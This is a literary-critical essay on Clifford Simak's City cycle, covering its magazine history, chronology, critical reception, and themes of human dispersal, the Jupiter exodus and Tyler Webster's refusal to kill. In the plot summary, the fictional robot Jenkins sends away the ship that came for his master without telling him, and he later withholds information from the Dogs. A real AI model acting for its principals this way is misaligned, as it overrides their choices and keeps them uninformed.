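# Robots and talking dogs as heirs to an abandoned Earth: Clifford Simak's City stories

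## What are the City stories, and how did they come to be written?

*City* is a science fiction book by the American newspaperman and writer Clifford D. Simak. It collects eight stories that magazines had published between 1944 and 1951. Gnome Press, a small New York science fiction house, released it in 1952. In the stories, which span some twelve thousand years, human beings give up their cities, then their planet and, in most cases, their bodies. Dogs that can speak and reason take over the Earth, with robots to do the work that requires hands. The City cycle consists of the eight stories in the book and a ninth, "Epilog" (1973).

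### A newspaperman from Wisconsin

Simak (1904–1988) grew up on a small farm at Millville, Wisconsin, in a log house that his father, an immigrant from the Prague area, had built. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg (1995), in *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City*, quotes Simak's memories of hunting raccoons at night with a long line of dogs and riding a bad-tempered grey mare to high school for four years. Simak thought he had lived in "the tail end of the pioneer days".

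Simak began working in newspapers in 1929 at the *Iron River Reporter* in Michigan and soon became its editor. He then worked at small papers in Iowa, North Dakota, Missouri and Minnesota until 1939, when he joined the copy desk of the *Minneapolis Star*. He became news editor there ten years later and retired in 1976. Although he wrote a book about the end of cities, he spent most of his adult life in one, nearly two hundred miles from Millville. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simak, Clifford D* treats his nostalgia for rural Wisconsin as that of an exile.

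Simak wrote fiction as a hobby. His first published story came out in December 1931, but the magazines of the Depression paid little and late, and he drifted away from them. He came back after John W. Campbell took over *Astounding Stories* in 1937 and soon renamed it *Astounding Science Fiction*. Campbell was the most influential editor the field has had. In a few years he introduced Robert Heinlein, Theodore Sturgeon and A. E. van Vogt to his readers, and he expected stories to follow logically from their premises. *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, by the bioethicist Peter Sýkora (2021), reports that Simak told a friend several times how much he owed Campbell. Campbell printed most of the City stories, delayed one and turned one down.

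### Nine stories, twelve thousand years

| Story | First publication | Time of the action |
|---|---|---|
| "City" | *Astounding*, May 1944 | 1990 |
| "Huddling Place" | *Astounding*, July 1944 | 2117 |
| "Census" | *Astounding*, September 1944 | 2183 |
| "Desertion" | *Astounding*, November 1944 | about 3000 |
| "Paradise" | *Astounding*, June 1946 | five years after "Desertion" |
| "Hobbies" | *Astounding*, November 1946 | about 4000 |
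| "Aesop" | *Astounding*, December 1947 | about 9000 |
| "The Simple Way" | *Fantastic Adventures*, January 1951, as "The Trouble with Ants" | about 14,000 |
| "Epilog" | *Astounding: John W. Campbell Memorial Anthology*, November 1973 | long after "The Simple Way" |

Seven of the eight original stories ran in *Astounding*, though people often write that all eight did. According to the publication record in *City*, an entry in an online bibliography of Gnome Press, the eighth appeared in *Fantastic Adventures*, a magazine of much lower standing.

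The dates inside the fiction are less firm. Those above come from the blogger johnnypez9 (2007), in *City*. The reference article by Daryl R. Coats (2019), *City by Clifford D. Simak*, also gives 2117 for "Huddling Place" and gaps of five thousand years on either side of "Aesop", but it puts only a little more than a century between "Census" and "Desertion". That would move the discovery of Jupiter's attractions from around 3000 to around 2300. A line in "Paradise", set five years after "Desertion", supports the later date. It says that "for more than a thousand years killing had been obsolete" as a factor in human affairs, which under the earlier date would mean since the Middle Ages. Both chronologies put "Hobbies" at roughly the year 4000, so the discrepancy does not affect the dates of the later stories.

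The plot, in brief, runs as follows.

By the 1990s private planes, atomic power and hydroponic farming have emptied the cities, and John J. Webster's family settles on a country estate. In 2117 his descendant Jerome, a surgeon, cannot bring himself to leave home for Mars to operate on the Martian philosopher Juwain, who dies with his great work unfinished. Jerome's grandson Bruce gives dogs speech. Joe, a long-lived mutant genius, starts ants on the way to civilisation.

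On Jupiter, Kent Fowler and his old dog Towser take the bodies of Lopers, the native life form, and find bliss. Fowler returns to Earth to tell people. Joe releases Juwain's completed philosophy, which lets people understand what Fowler felt, and nearly all of humanity leaves for Jupiter. A thousand years later, Jon Webster seals off Geneva, the last human city, so that the Dogs can develop undisturbed, and goes into endless sleep.

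The Dogs, guarded by the Websters' robot Jenkins, draw the other animals into a brotherhood without killing. When one of the few remaining humans kills a robin with a bow, Jenkins leads the humans away to a parallel world. He returns five thousand years later and finds the ants' building spreading across the Earth. He consults the sleeping Jon Webster, who recommends poisoning the ants. Jenkins doesn't tell the Dogs this, and they also leave for another world. In "Epilog" the ants have died out, and Jenkins departs with robots from the stars.

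Bruce Webster's work on his dogs is an early example of what science fiction readers now call uplift, the deliberate raising of an animal species to human-like intelligence or speech. The word came later, and Mark R. Kelly, in Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell*, credits the novelist David Brin with making it popular.

### From magazine pages to a book

Simak did not plan the City stories as a book. In the 1940s magazine stories were usually not reprinted, since only a few tiny private presses published science fiction in hardcover. Around 1950 those presses began reprinting stories from back issues of *Astounding*, and Gnome Press was especially active. In 1950 it had collected Isaac Asimov's robot stories as *I, Robot*, and *City* came about in much the same way. Science fiction readers call such a book a fix-up, meaning a volume that joins stories first published separately, often with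 new text to link them.

The new text in *City* consists of an "Editor's Preface" and eight "Notes", one before each tale, in which dog scholars of the far future argue over whether human beings ever existed. Simak wrote them for the Gnome edition, and they let the publisher print "A New Science Fiction Novel" on the jacket. In the *City* entry, the bibliographer calls that label utterly false and says it was used because novels sold better than collections. The eighth story also got its new title, "The Simple Way", at that time.

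Gnome printed 5,000 copies at $2.75 and was careless about details. The copyright page lists seven earlier stories as sources but omits "Desertion", which many critics consider central to the book. The jacket misspells the name of its artist, Frank Kelly Freas. The book opens with an old man watching an automatic lawnmower, and in June 1952 Simak's own newspaper pointed out that such a machine had been front-page news the week before. Simak was a little embarrassed and felt that science fiction writers ought to be more than eight years ahead of events.

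Kelly calls the book "a beautiful work" but thinks it suffers from having been written piecemeal, because each story introduces a new idea, sometimes to solve a problem set up by the previous one. He also notes the gap of a year and a half between "Desertion" and "Paradise", as though Simak had needed time to decide whether to go on. This history affects how much weight a reader should give the order of events. The ideas of talking dogs, ants, Jupiter and parallel worlds came to Simak one after another over several years, and nobody has produced an outline from 1944 that contains them all.

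Simak wrote the ninth story, "Epilog", for a memorial anthology to Campbell, who died in 1971. The writer and editor Harry Harrison compiled the book from new stories by authors whom Campbell had published. (Sýkora's article dates the death to 1977, which must be a mistake, since the anthology came out in 1973.) Simak was reluctant at first when Harrison invited him to contribute. According to Sýkora, he felt that the eight earlier tales already formed a complete whole, the saga of the Websters and the Dogs, so he wrote the ninth as the robot Jenkins's own story. No Note precedes it, because by then the Dogs have gone and could not have handed it down.

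Random House published the anthology in November 1973, according to Telltale Books' *Epilog*. Sources differ on when the story was added to *City*. Coats gives 1980, while the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and the Gnome Press bibliography both give 1981. The later date is better supported, because Author Wars' *City* describes a copy of the Ace paperback marked "This Ace Printing: October 1981", with an author's note by Simak on the history of "Epilog". Only some later editions include the story, so readers of *City* may have read different endings.

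### Readers' ratings and prizes

*Astounding* reported each month how readers had ranked the contents of an issue, and Silverberg gives the results for four of the City stories. "City" came fourth, which Silverberg blames on its folksy opening about an old man grumbling on a lawn. "Huddling Place" and "Census" each came second, both times behind an instalment of Raymond F. Jones's serial *Renaissance*. "Aesop", in December 1947, came first, ahead of an instalment of E. E. Smith's long-awaited *Children of the Lens*. Silverberg concludes that Campbell's readers had come to see that Simak was doing something special. The rankings fit that conclusion, but they depend on what else was in each issue, and Silverberg does not give the results for "Desertion", "Paradise" and "Hobbies".

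The book won the 1953 International Fantasy Award, then the leading prize in the field, over competitors including Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*. It never won a Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year, although a 1973 Ace printing calls it a Hugo winner. Kelly attributes the mistake to confusion with the International Fantasy Award.

A second, more recent confusion comes from the convention's 2020 retrospective vote on the fiction of 1944. According to The Hugo Awards' *1945 Retro-Hugo Awards* (2020), "City" won best novelette, a category for work between a short story and a novella in length. The award was for the story in the May 1944 issue, not the 1952 book. Sýkora treats the result as a late confirmation of the book's excellence, which a vote on one story cannot strictly show. "Desertion" and "Huddling Place" were finalists for best short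 story and lost to Ray Bradbury's "I, Rocket". "City" won even though it is the only City story that we know readers in 1944 ranked as low as fourth, and sharing its title with a famous book may have helped.

### What Campbell delayed and what he refused

Two of the nine stories had trouble with Campbell, and it helps to keep the record apart from the guesses about his motives.

Drawing on David W. Wixon's account, Sýkora reports that Simak sent "Desertion" to Campbell in July 1943 and that Campbell at first refused it. Wixon, a close friend of Simak who became his literary executor, read the surviving journals and rejected manuscripts, according to his publisher's profile, Open Road Media's *David W. Wixon*. "Desertion" appeared in November 1944, after Campbell had printed "City", "Huddling Place" and "Census", which take place earlier in the fictional history. If the date in the journals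 is right, Simak may well have written "Desertion", in which people give up their human bodies, before he wrote the stories about the Webster family.

Wixon calls the delay a mystery. "Desertion" contains no hint that it belongs to a series, so he sees no reason to hold it unless somebody had already realised that it could set up a sequel, the later "Paradise". He suggests that Simak or Campbell may already have had the whole sequence in mind. Wixon, Simak's executor, offers this as a guess. It also fits poorly with Sýkora's wording, which implies that the editor refused the story rather than holding it for the right moment.

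Sýkora prefers a different explanation. Campbell saw science fiction as the optimistic literature of a technological age, with "goals ahead larger than those we know", and a story in which a man finds it better to stop being human would have gone against that. Sýkora presents this as a hypothesis that needs further research in Simak's journals and Campbell's letters. But Campbell did print "Desertion", and later "Paradise", in which nearly the whole species follows Fowler's example, and "Aesop", in which a robot removes the last active humans from Earth. Sýkora replies that "Aesop" offers a kind of compromise, because humanity gets a fresh start in another world. That may be so, but it does not explain why Campbell printed "Paradise", which offers no such consolation.

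The evidence that Campbell refused "The Trouble with Ants", and for his reason, is Simak's own recollection. Many years later, when somebody asked why the story had gone to *Fantastic Adventures*, Simak answered that, as he remembered it, Campbell had written "that he thought we had enough of the series". Simak took him at his word and did not argue.

That may not have been the real reason. Silverberg reports that other writers, "less kind-hearted than Simak" or better acquainted with Campbell's prejudices, suspected that he would not publish a story so hopeless about the human future on Earth, in which the planet passes to ants without a fight. Silverberg also suggests that Campbell may have found the ending too inconclusive for a famous series. Sýkora extends the suspicion about pessimism to the Dogs, who also fail to keep the Earth. Campbell had not already accepted that in an earlier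 story, so the conjecture is more plausible for "The Trouble with Ants" than for "Desertion". It is still a conjecture, because although more than three years passed between "Aesop" and the printing of its sequel, an editor who felt that the series had run its course would have acted the same way.

### Heirs to what?

Simak later described the series as a protest against war, and Silverberg calls *City* "basically an excursion into misanthropy". John Ower (1979), in *"Aesop" and the Ambiguity of Clifford Simak's City*, accepts that the book attacks human brutality and hunger for power, but argues that its preference for dogs over people is only part of its meaning, since both civilisations have strengths and weaknesses. These readings raise the cycle's central question: whether the best human ideals live on in the Dogs and robots, or whether Simak leaves the Earth to these heirs because he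 has judged humans unfit to keep it. Both could be true if the heirs keep those ideals better than humans did.

Four things pass from humanity to different recipients in these stories, so the question is hard to answer if "inheritance" means only one thing.

Descent is the plainest link to humanity. The mutants have human parents, and so do the people Jenkins takes to another world. The converts on Jupiter are a doubtful case. They have alien bodies, but each was once a particular man or woman, and Fowler can return to his human form after five years and remember everything. The Dogs and the robots have no human ancestors.

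The second is ideals, which can survive in a people's successors whether or not the people survive. This is value continuity, and the successors need not be descendants. The Dogs refuse to kill, as does Tyler Webster in "Paradise", who could stop the exodus by killing Fowler and expects "the end of all the ideals and all the dreams of mankind" if he doesn't. The stories leave open whether the Dogs inherited their rule from him or would have reached it without him.

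Memory can be separate from both. Jenkins served the Websters in person and remembers them for thousands of years. The Dogs of the Notes have only the tales, and several of their scholars think Man is a myth, so a dog may live by a human ideal without believing that humans ever existed.

Humans abandon the planet last, most of them by choice, and Jon Webster shuts the rest away so that the Dogs can have it. The Dogs hold the Earth for about ten thousand years, then give it up to the ants, who have no human ancestry and are willing to crowd out every other creature.

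## How does humanity lose its hold on Earth before it leaves?

In the first three stories, which span roughly two hundred years, people give up most of what ties them to the Earth and to each other. Nobody intends this, and it happens before anyone thinks of moving to Jupiter.

### Why the cities empty

"City" opens in a suburb that most of its residents have left. The online Simak Bibliography puts the year at 1992, but the story implies 1990, because William Stevens, the old man everybody calls Gramp, remembers a neighbour planting an elm in May 1946, forty-four years earlier.

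Gramp walks past the abandoned houses and goes over why people left them, in a passage that the review site SF Magazines quotes at length. Family planes and helicopters let people live far from their work. Hydroponics, or growing crops without soil, put farms out of business, and land became so cheap that a family could buy many acres for less than the price of a city lot. New building methods cut the cost of a house to less than half of what it had been before the war, and owners could alter these houses on a whim. So people walked away from their old homes.

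Hydroponics has ruined the small farmers, and many of them now squat in the empty houses, where they garden and hunt rabbits. The police chief wants to burn down the houses, which the city owns because the former residents stopped paying taxes. John J. Webster, Gramp's son-in-law and secretary of the chamber of commerce, tells the council that the city as an institution is dead. The council fires him, and his old boss makes sure no other city will hire him.

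Webster then goes to the Bureau of Human Adjustment, which finds new work and new ways of living for people displaced by technology. Taylor, its head, explains that when atomic power arrived, a world committee chose to introduce it as fast as possible rather than gradually, which would have given people time to adapt. Atomic power and hydroponics each destroyed a set of jobs, and the Bureau has been dealing with the results ever since.

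Meanwhile the squatters arm themselves, and Gramp aims an ornamental cannon at the city hall. The cannon blows up, and the police start burning houses. The fight ends when Henry Adams, grandson of the man who planted the elm, announces that he has paid the back taxes and owns the houses. His family made its fortune by getting into atomic power early. He plans to have the courts dissolve the city's charter and to turn the suburb into a museum, with the squatters as caretakers and Webster as manager. SF Magazines finds the standoff contrived, and its outcome does depend on a rich stranger arriving in time. The terms are also odd, because the city survives as an exhibit. Farming survives in a similar way when Ole Johnson, the last farmer Gramp knows, decides to turn his farm into a holiday attraction.

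### What reviewers make of the work and the money

Several reviewers doubt that this economy could exist. Cora Buhlert, in *Retro Review*, points out that hydroponics suits lettuce and tomatoes but not grain, which takes up the most farmland, so the land would never have come free. She repeats another reviewer's question about where the wealth for the great estates comes from. The later stories partly answer it with atomic power and robot labour, but Simak never explains who pays for either. Kelly, in *Black Gate*, asks whether everybody on Earth really has an estate with robot servants, and suspects that Simak assumed everyone shared his taste for the country. Buhlert adds that the move to the suburbs later reversed, because children who grew up bored there went back to the cities. She also notes that everyone who decides anything in "City" is a white man, while the women exist mainly to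 nag their husbands into moving.

Buhlert complains more sharply about the story's treatment of work. Taylor, an official, claims that the farmers had no skills beyond growing crops and handling animals, and Buhlert concludes that neither he nor Simak can ever have met a farmer. Simak grew up on a farm, so her remark fits only Taylor, whose contempt Simak need not have shared. Buhlert herself thinks that Simak sympathizes with Gramp and the displaced farmers. The blog Science Fiction Ruminations goes further and connects the story with the third-party politics of Simak's Minnesota, which sided with farmers and unions against big business.

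Adventures Fantastic's *Retro Hugos* instead reads the story as a contest between collectivists and individualists, with the squatters defending their freedom against an agency that steers people for their own good. This reading has some support, since the Bureau often adjusts people without telling them. Buhlert replies that the real individualists are the families who leave for their estates, while the squatters and even the council are trying to keep some kind of society going. The next story supports her, because its trouble begins with a man who has nobody living near him.

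### Did people flee the atomic bomb?

The May 1944 magazine text of "City" does not say that the threat of atomic war helped to empty the cities, though many summaries do. Science Fiction Ruminations compared it with the 1952 book and found that Simak's main additions, about a paperback page in all, concern nuclear war. In the 1944 version, atomic power meant industry and lost jobs. The idea of a bomb was already available, since *Astounding* that year also printed Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", which described a uranium bomb in enough detail to bring an investigator to Campbell's office.

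SF Magazines discusses "City" as printed in an anthology of stories from 1944 and describes a speech about atomic war, so the anthology evidently reprinted the later version of the story. A reader of that volume could easily mistake a Cold War passage for a prediction made before Hiroshima.

Even in the book, fear is a doubtful cause of the dispersal. Science Fiction Ruminations treats the added passages as a further reason for it, and the Simak Bibliography describes the threat of war decentralising industry. But in the new dialogue Gramp remarks that all the atom bombs in the world couldn't scare people out of the cities, whereas with "cheap land and family planes" they scattered like rabbits. In his enlarged speech to the council, Webster likewise says that people had already gone, so "there were no targets and there was no war". In both passages peace results from the dispersal, and convenience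 remains the motive.

In the magazine version, people drift out of the cities because it is pleasant. The revised book version adds that leaving saved them from destroying one another, which makes it harder to call the move simply a mistake.

Simak's later story "Full Cycle" (1955), in which a history professor lives through the collapse of the city, instead makes nuclear terror the main cause. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* (2024) places it among his many stories about nuclear terror.

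### The surgeon who stayed at home

"Huddling Place" begins in 2117 with the funeral of Nelson Webster. His son Jerome is satisfied with the family's way of life. Men have left the cities, which he calls the "huddling places" of the twentieth century, where a herd instinct kept them together against enemies who no longer exist. They now live in peace on manorial estates, with "robots in place of serfs". They seldom need to travel because they can send their images anywhere in the world by turning a dial.

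Before he became a recluse, Jerome spent five years on Mars studying the Martian brain, and according to Coats he wrote the first reference work on Martian physiology. His friend Juwain now talks to him by projected image and asks about his reluctance to visit. When Jerome sees his son Thomas off to Mars at the spaceport, he panics in the open and begs the robot Jenkins to get him home. Jenkins tells him that Jerome's father and grandfather suffered from the same thing. Jerome investigates and finds that hardly anyone wants to leave home any more.

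Then a man named Claybourne calls from Mars to say that Juwain will die without an operation that only Jerome can perform. Jerome says he can't come. Claybourne tells him that Juwain is close to completing a philosophy of enormous value to mankind, and that a ship will come for him. Jerome fights down his fear, packs and waits. At last Jenkins mentions that two men came for him some time ago, and that he sent them away because his master could not possibly go. Jerome sits down and feels the walls close in on him like a trap. His study has become a place for huddling, the word he had used for cities.

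Accounts differ on the size of the loss. In Simak Bibliography's *Huddling Place*, it is ten thousand years of progress in two generations. In "Census", as printed in the September issue of Astounding (1944), it is a hundred thousand years. By then nobody can describe what the finished work would have contained. Jerome's grandson Bruce mentions only new viewpoints that might have cleared away "the muddle of four thousand years of human thought".

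The blame is harder to assign than the family thinks. In "Census" Bruce says that his grandfather "muffed" the chance. His visitor answers that Jerome tried to go, and that nobody can fight agoraphobia. Neither mentions Jenkins, the robot who turned the ship away. Jenkins had good reason, given what he had seen of three generations, but he did it on the one day when Jerome had packed. Simak leaves open whether Jerome would have walked out to the ship.

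### The man who wants nothing

"Census" takes place more than sixty years later, when Thomas is about to turn eighty-six. Its dialogue does not quite fit the chronology, because Bruce and his guest agree that the ruined farmers took to the woods three hundred years ago, yet in "City" those farmers were still squatting in the suburbs in 1990. Simak seems never to have reconciled the two accounts.

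The guest is Richard Grant, a census taker for the World Committee, which has replaced national governments. The Committee has relaxed its control over daily life, and the people the Websters call ridge runners no longer answer to it. Many descend from farmers who could not fit into industrial work, the sort of people Taylor's Bureau failed to adjust. They hunt, grow a few crops, and sometimes steal. Grant counts them on foot, with a pack on his back, because they would not trust a man who arrived any other way.

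Grant is really looking for mutants, human beings with exceptional mental powers. Strange, anonymous music and literature have been turning up, and the Committee suspects that unknown mutants produced them. Grant reasons that mutants have always existed, as great scientists, businessmen or crooks, and that most members of the Committee are mutants themselves. But these people grew up among others and adapted their thinking to fit in, which left them in what he calls a "groove of logic". He hopes that a mutant who grew up outside society, without that groove, could finish the work of the Martian Juwain, whose notes he carries with him.

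Grant finds that the man he is looking for is Joe. Twenty years earlier, Joe stopped on the Websters' lawn, looked over Thomas's shoulder at a design for a starship drive that would not work, pointed out the fault and left. He mends Grant's broken atomic gun in the dark and vanishes before Grant can thank him. He has also repaired the machinery on Dave Baxter's ridge farm for generations. Joe can hear thoughts. He is 163 years old, describes himself as "scarcely adolescent", and has given some ants the beginnings of a civilisation for his own amusement.

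Grant asks Joe to help the human race, and Joe asks why. Grant offers money, which Joe doesn't need, then fame, which disgusts him, and then gratitude, which Joe says does not last. When Grant appeals to the future of the race, Joe replies that a man's race ends when he dies, "so far as he's concerned". He sees no reason to do anything for people not yet born. But he reads the notes because they might interest him, notices an error, and keeps the answer to himself.

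While Joe reads, Grant realises what he and the Committee overlooked. The need for other people's approval has held humanity together, as hunger held the ants to a fixed social pattern, and Joe does not have that need. Grant had wanted a mind that neighbours had never shaped, but he had assumed it would still care what they thought of it.

"Census" itself contains evidence against the simplest form of Grant's argument, which blames Joe's indifference on his freedom from society. Baxter lives as far from government as Joe does, yet he invites a stranger to dinner within minutes of meeting him. The Websters live alone on their hill and are almost sick with the need for approval. Thomas hopes his starship will wipe out the stigma of Juwain's death, and Bruce's work on speaking dogs is partly a way of making up for it. Isolation from society does not seem to be enough to explain Joe. Baxter and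 the Websters have families, whereas Joe has outlived everyone he might have grown up with and expects to live another thousand years. A man in that position might well stop caring about ordinary people wherever he lived. Joe's mutation may also have made him indifferent from the start, and Grant has no other free mutant to compare him with.

### Technology, solitude, blood and luck

Technology makes all this possible but doesn't quite cause it. Planes and cheap houses let people scatter, and the device that projects Jerome's image lets him get by with little walking, but a spaceship is also ready to take him to Juwain. When Simak does blame someone over technology, in Taylor's account of the atomic decision, he blames the committee for putting speed ahead of people's ability to adapt.

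The Webster men's fear of leaving home apparently comes after years in the house, so it looks more like a habit that each father passes to his son than an inherited defect. Jerome lived on Mars as a younger man, his son leaves for Mars without trouble, and in "Census" his grandson Allen is flying to Alpha Centauri. The case for inherited temperament rests on Jenkins's remark about three generations. Kelly presumes that the Bureau's secret adjustments explain the fear, but nothing in the three stories connects them, and the Bureau's clients were displaced workers, not the owners of estates.

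The fear may have become so common for a simpler reason. "Census" mentions that pioneers have drained Earth's population for two centuries. If the people who could bear to leave have left, a growing share of those who remain will be people who can't. Simak does not draw this conclusion, but it would also explain how humans can be losing their hold on Earth while they settle other planets.

Luck plays a large part when Juwain falls ill at the wrong time and Jenkins answers the door before Jerome does. But the accident does so much damage because only one surgeon can operate, and he lives among people who never expect him to go anywhere. If Jerome had lived in a town, a neighbour might have seen the ship land. Isolation seems the most likely underlying cause, since it turns an ordinary misunderstanding into a permanent loss.

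This is in tension with Simak's evident love of the country. According to Mystery File, he used the word "pastoral" of his own work at least twice in the foreword to his 1977 collection *Skirmish*. Science Fiction Ruminations calls the label misleading, and reports that Simak admitted in interviews to having built his rural world out of nostalgia. The stories contain two kinds of country life. The Webster estate has lawns and servants, and no one there has to work or meet a neighbour. The Baxter farm has pumpkins in the field, squirrel dumplings for dinner and two boys sleeping in the loft. Grant, lying on a cornshuck mattress, wonders whether the ridge runners have chosen the best way after all.

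Simak gives the farm some of the blame. Baxter's boys would rather hunt and fish than work, and his machines keep breaking down. He is waiting for Joe to mend them, as Joe has done since Baxter's grandfather's time, and doesn't know that Joe does it as a joke.

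## Why do nearly all humans choose Jupiter?

In "Huddling Place" Jerome Webster finds that hardly anyone on Earth wants to leave home any more, yet in "Paradise" nearly everyone leaves for Jupiter and a different body. Simak prepares for this change in "Desertion", where he invents a life better than the human one. In "Paradise" he gives people on Earth a way to know that it is better before they try it.

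### The men who do not return

The Jupiter of "Desertion" has solid ground, which the real planet lacks. The pressure is fifteen thousand pounds per square inch, alkaline rain never stops, and the staff of the Jovian Survey Commission live in a few domes. According to Simak Bibliography's *Desertion*, every attempt to colonise the planet has failed, so the Commission has begun to adapt people to Jupiter. Its matter converter turns them into Lopers, the most intelligent native creatures. The novelist James Blish later named this approach pantropy, and "Desertion" is one of the earliest stories about it.

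Simak hardly explains the converter, and Silverberg calls the process "essentially magic". But the plot depends on the converter working in both directions. A Loper who walks back into the dome can become a man again, so the Commission can't understand why nobody does.

When the story begins, four men have gone out, "two by two", and not returned. Kent Fowler, the head of Dome No. 3, sends a fifth, young Harold Allen, with orders to investigate nothing and come back. Allen doesn't return either. Miss Stanley, who operates the converter, thinks Fowler is sending men to their deaths, and she lets him see it. Adventures Fantastic points out that she is neither young nor a love interest, which was unusual for a woman in a magazine story of 1944. She is a competent technician whose opinion Fowler can't easily dismiss.

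Fowler could justify sending the men by saying that all five volunteered and that a habitable Jupiter would be worth the risk. After Allen disappears, Fowler stops relying on that justification and decides to go himself. He takes Towser, his old, flea-bitten dog, who would be unhappy if left behind.

### What Fowler and Towser find

To the people in the dome, Jupiter is swirling cloud and lashing rain. Fowler, through a Loper's eyes, can see past the storm and finds the clouds beautiful. A waterfall of ammonia makes music. Towser, whose thoughts he can now hear, remarks that the music is vibrations of falling water. When Fowler objects that Towser doesn't know about vibrations, Towser replies that the idea just popped into his head.

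The same thing then happens to Fowler. He puts the colours in the waterfall in the order of the spectrum, and a formula comes to him for a metal that can withstand Jupiter's pressure, although he knows nothing about metals or colours. The formula would be very useful to the Commission, but Fowler is already losing interest in its work.

He guesses that he and Towser are using their whole brains for the first time, and that creatures from Earth may be "the morons of the universe". In the passage that SF Magazines quotes, he also blames the human body, which he thinks is badly equipped for thinking and may lack some of the senses needed for true knowledge. Then he looks back at the dome and thinks of the men inside, who walk alone "in terrible loneliness". They talk with their tongues, like Boy Scouts signalling with flags, and can't touch one another's minds as he can touch Towser's.

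That thought helps to explain why Jupiter will appeal to the people of Earth, who have been living far apart for generations. Sýkora argues that Simak's humans prefer to live as individuals once technology allows it, and that this puts Simak at odds with the tradition, going back to Aristotle, that treats people as social by nature. The first three stories partly support him. But once Fowler has left the human body, he is struck by how lonely it was, and he counts contact with another mind among the best things about his new body. People may have left the cities because it was pleasant to do so, yet still have lacked a kind of contact that the cities had not given them either.

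Neither Fowler nor Towser will go back. "They would turn me back into a dog," Towser says, and Fowler answers, "And me, back into a man." Towser would lose speech, reason and health. Fowler was in better condition, but Buhlert writes that the limitations of his old body would be too much for him to bear even for a short while. He pities the people in the dome, who don't know what they are missing. Man and dog give the same reason in almost the same words, and in their new bodies they see little difference between the old ones. Bruce Webster needed surgery and years of work to make dogs talk, while the converter gives Towser speech in one step and improves his master too.

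The title "Desertion" suits this ending. According to Adventures Fantastic, man and dog desert all they once were. Fowler also deserts his post as commander of the dome, leaving Miss Stanley without the answer he went out to get. Sýkora thinks "Desertion" would have been a better title for the whole book than *City*, because it names the main theme, the end of human beings on Earth.

Editors have reprinted "Desertion" on its own many times, and Silverberg calls it the key to the book. Readers of the Internet Speculative Fiction Database rate it 8.67 out of 10, according to Casual Debris' *Casual Shorts & the ISFdb Top Short Fiction # 49* (2025), whose reviewer gives it a 7. SF Magazines suggests that "Census" and "Desertion" are stories against the galactic empire, in which humanity quietly fades away instead of subduing the universe. In "Desertion", however, the people who fade from human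 view are happier for it.

### Fowler comes back

"Paradise" opens outside the same dome five years later. Fowler is still a Loper. He went out to learn what Jupiter was like so that he could tell people, and he thinks himself a coward for putting it off because he dreads becoming a man again. He goes in alone, because Towser's dog body was so worn out that Towser might die in it before he could get back.

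In "Desertion" Fowler could not face going back to his old body for even a short time, so his return is good evidence of what the converter leaves intact. His sense of obligation to other people survived the change and five years of bliss. But he took that long to act on it, and he is the only one of the six men who went out to bring back the news.

On Earth, Fowler takes the news to Tyler Webster, chairman of the World Committee (Coats's *City* calls him president). He can't explain what he knows, because human words stand for things that humans have seen, heard and felt, and he wants to describe senses his listeners don't have. They see only a man who disappeared for five years and now claims to have been in paradise, as a lunatic or a drug addict might. If nothing more had happened, a few adventurous people might have followed him, and the rest would have remained on their estates.

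### The philosophy arrives

People leave Earth because of Joe, the mutant who read Juwain's unfinished notes in "Census" and kept the answer to himself. He now releases the completed philosophy and explains to Tyler what it does. It lets a person sense another's viewpoint, including how the speaker feels about what he is saying. Joe says this "won't necessarily make you agree with that viewpoint", but the listener must accept the validity of the speaker's ideas and knowledge, and of the thought behind the words.

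The philosophy gives Fowler what he needs, because people can now sense what he means instead of having to judge his sanity from his description. They can do this without becoming telepaths like the mutants. Joe spreads the ability with a device like a kaleidoscope, which alters the mind of whoever looks into it.

Sýkora thinks Joe acts out of childish playfulness, which fits his character in "Census". Joe has not become willing to help humanity, and he does people this favour just when it will empty the planet.

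In 2117 Claybourne expected the philosophy to advance humanity enormously within two generations. If Jerome Webster had saved Juwain, people would have had those two generations, and perhaps many more, to use it on Earth before anyone became a Loper. They might have learned from it how to live with one another. It would also have eased the loneliness that Fowler sees in them from Jupiter, because it would have let them sense each other's viewpoints, which is much of what he enjoys about Towser's company. Because Jerome stayed at home and Joe kept the answer, people receive the philosophy together with the news of Jupiter, and the first important thing they learn through it is that they would be happier there.

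### Tyler Webster's choice

Tyler sees what will happen if Fowler speaks to the people, and he considers killing him. To show how shocking this would be, Simak says that no man has killed another for 125 years and that killing has played no part in deciding human affairs for more than a thousand. Both can be true if private murders continued for most of that millennium after wars and assassinations had stopped. Tyler would be bringing back the kind of killing that ended first, since he would be a ruler killing a man to stop him from telling people something.

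The argument for the killing is that one man's death would let the human race continue, along with everything it has hoped to do. Millions have died in wars for much less. Tyler also can't count on anyone else to prevent the exodus, because the people who would have to resist the temptation will feel it themselves.

The argument against killing is the rule "Thou shalt not kill", which makes no exception for emergencies. Sýkora compares Tyler with his ancestor Jerome, because in both cases the fate of humanity depends on one Webster. Jerome failed because he could not overcome his fear, while Tyler lets the human race go because he will not break the rule. Sýkora concludes that for Simak even the extinction of humanity doesn't justify killing one person, and more generally that in Simak's work the ethics of deontology "always win over utilitarianism". Deontology is the view that some acts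 are wrong whatever good they would bring about, and utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone's well-being.

Sýkora is right about what Tyler does, but wrong to call his temptation utilitarian. A utilitarian who believed Fowler's report would welcome the exodus, because everyone who goes to Jupiter becomes happier, cleverer and less alone. It would be the greatest gain in well-being in history, so killing Fowler to prevent it would be wrong on utilitarian grounds as well as on grounds of duty. That conclusion might change if Lopers have no children, since a utilitarian may also count the people who would otherwise have been born, but Simak doesn't give enough facts to settle it. Tyler wants to kill Fowler out of loyalty to the human species and its ideals, whether or not its members would be better off without them.

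His loyalty does not give him a clear reason to kill either. The refusal to kill is one of the ideals Tyler fears losing, perhaps the one people found hardest to achieve. If he saves the race by murdering a man for telling the truth, the people who remain on Earth will owe their future to an act they all condemn.

Tyler also can't be certain that killing Fowler would save the species. Fowler is the only witness to have come back, but five other men are living on Jupiter, and any of them might one day feel the same obligation. The converter still exists, and anyone curious enough could use it. To keep people on Earth, Tyler would have to shut the domes and go on guarding the secret, perhaps by killing again. He could lock Fowler up instead of killing him, but a government that imprisons people for accurate reports has given up another ideal.

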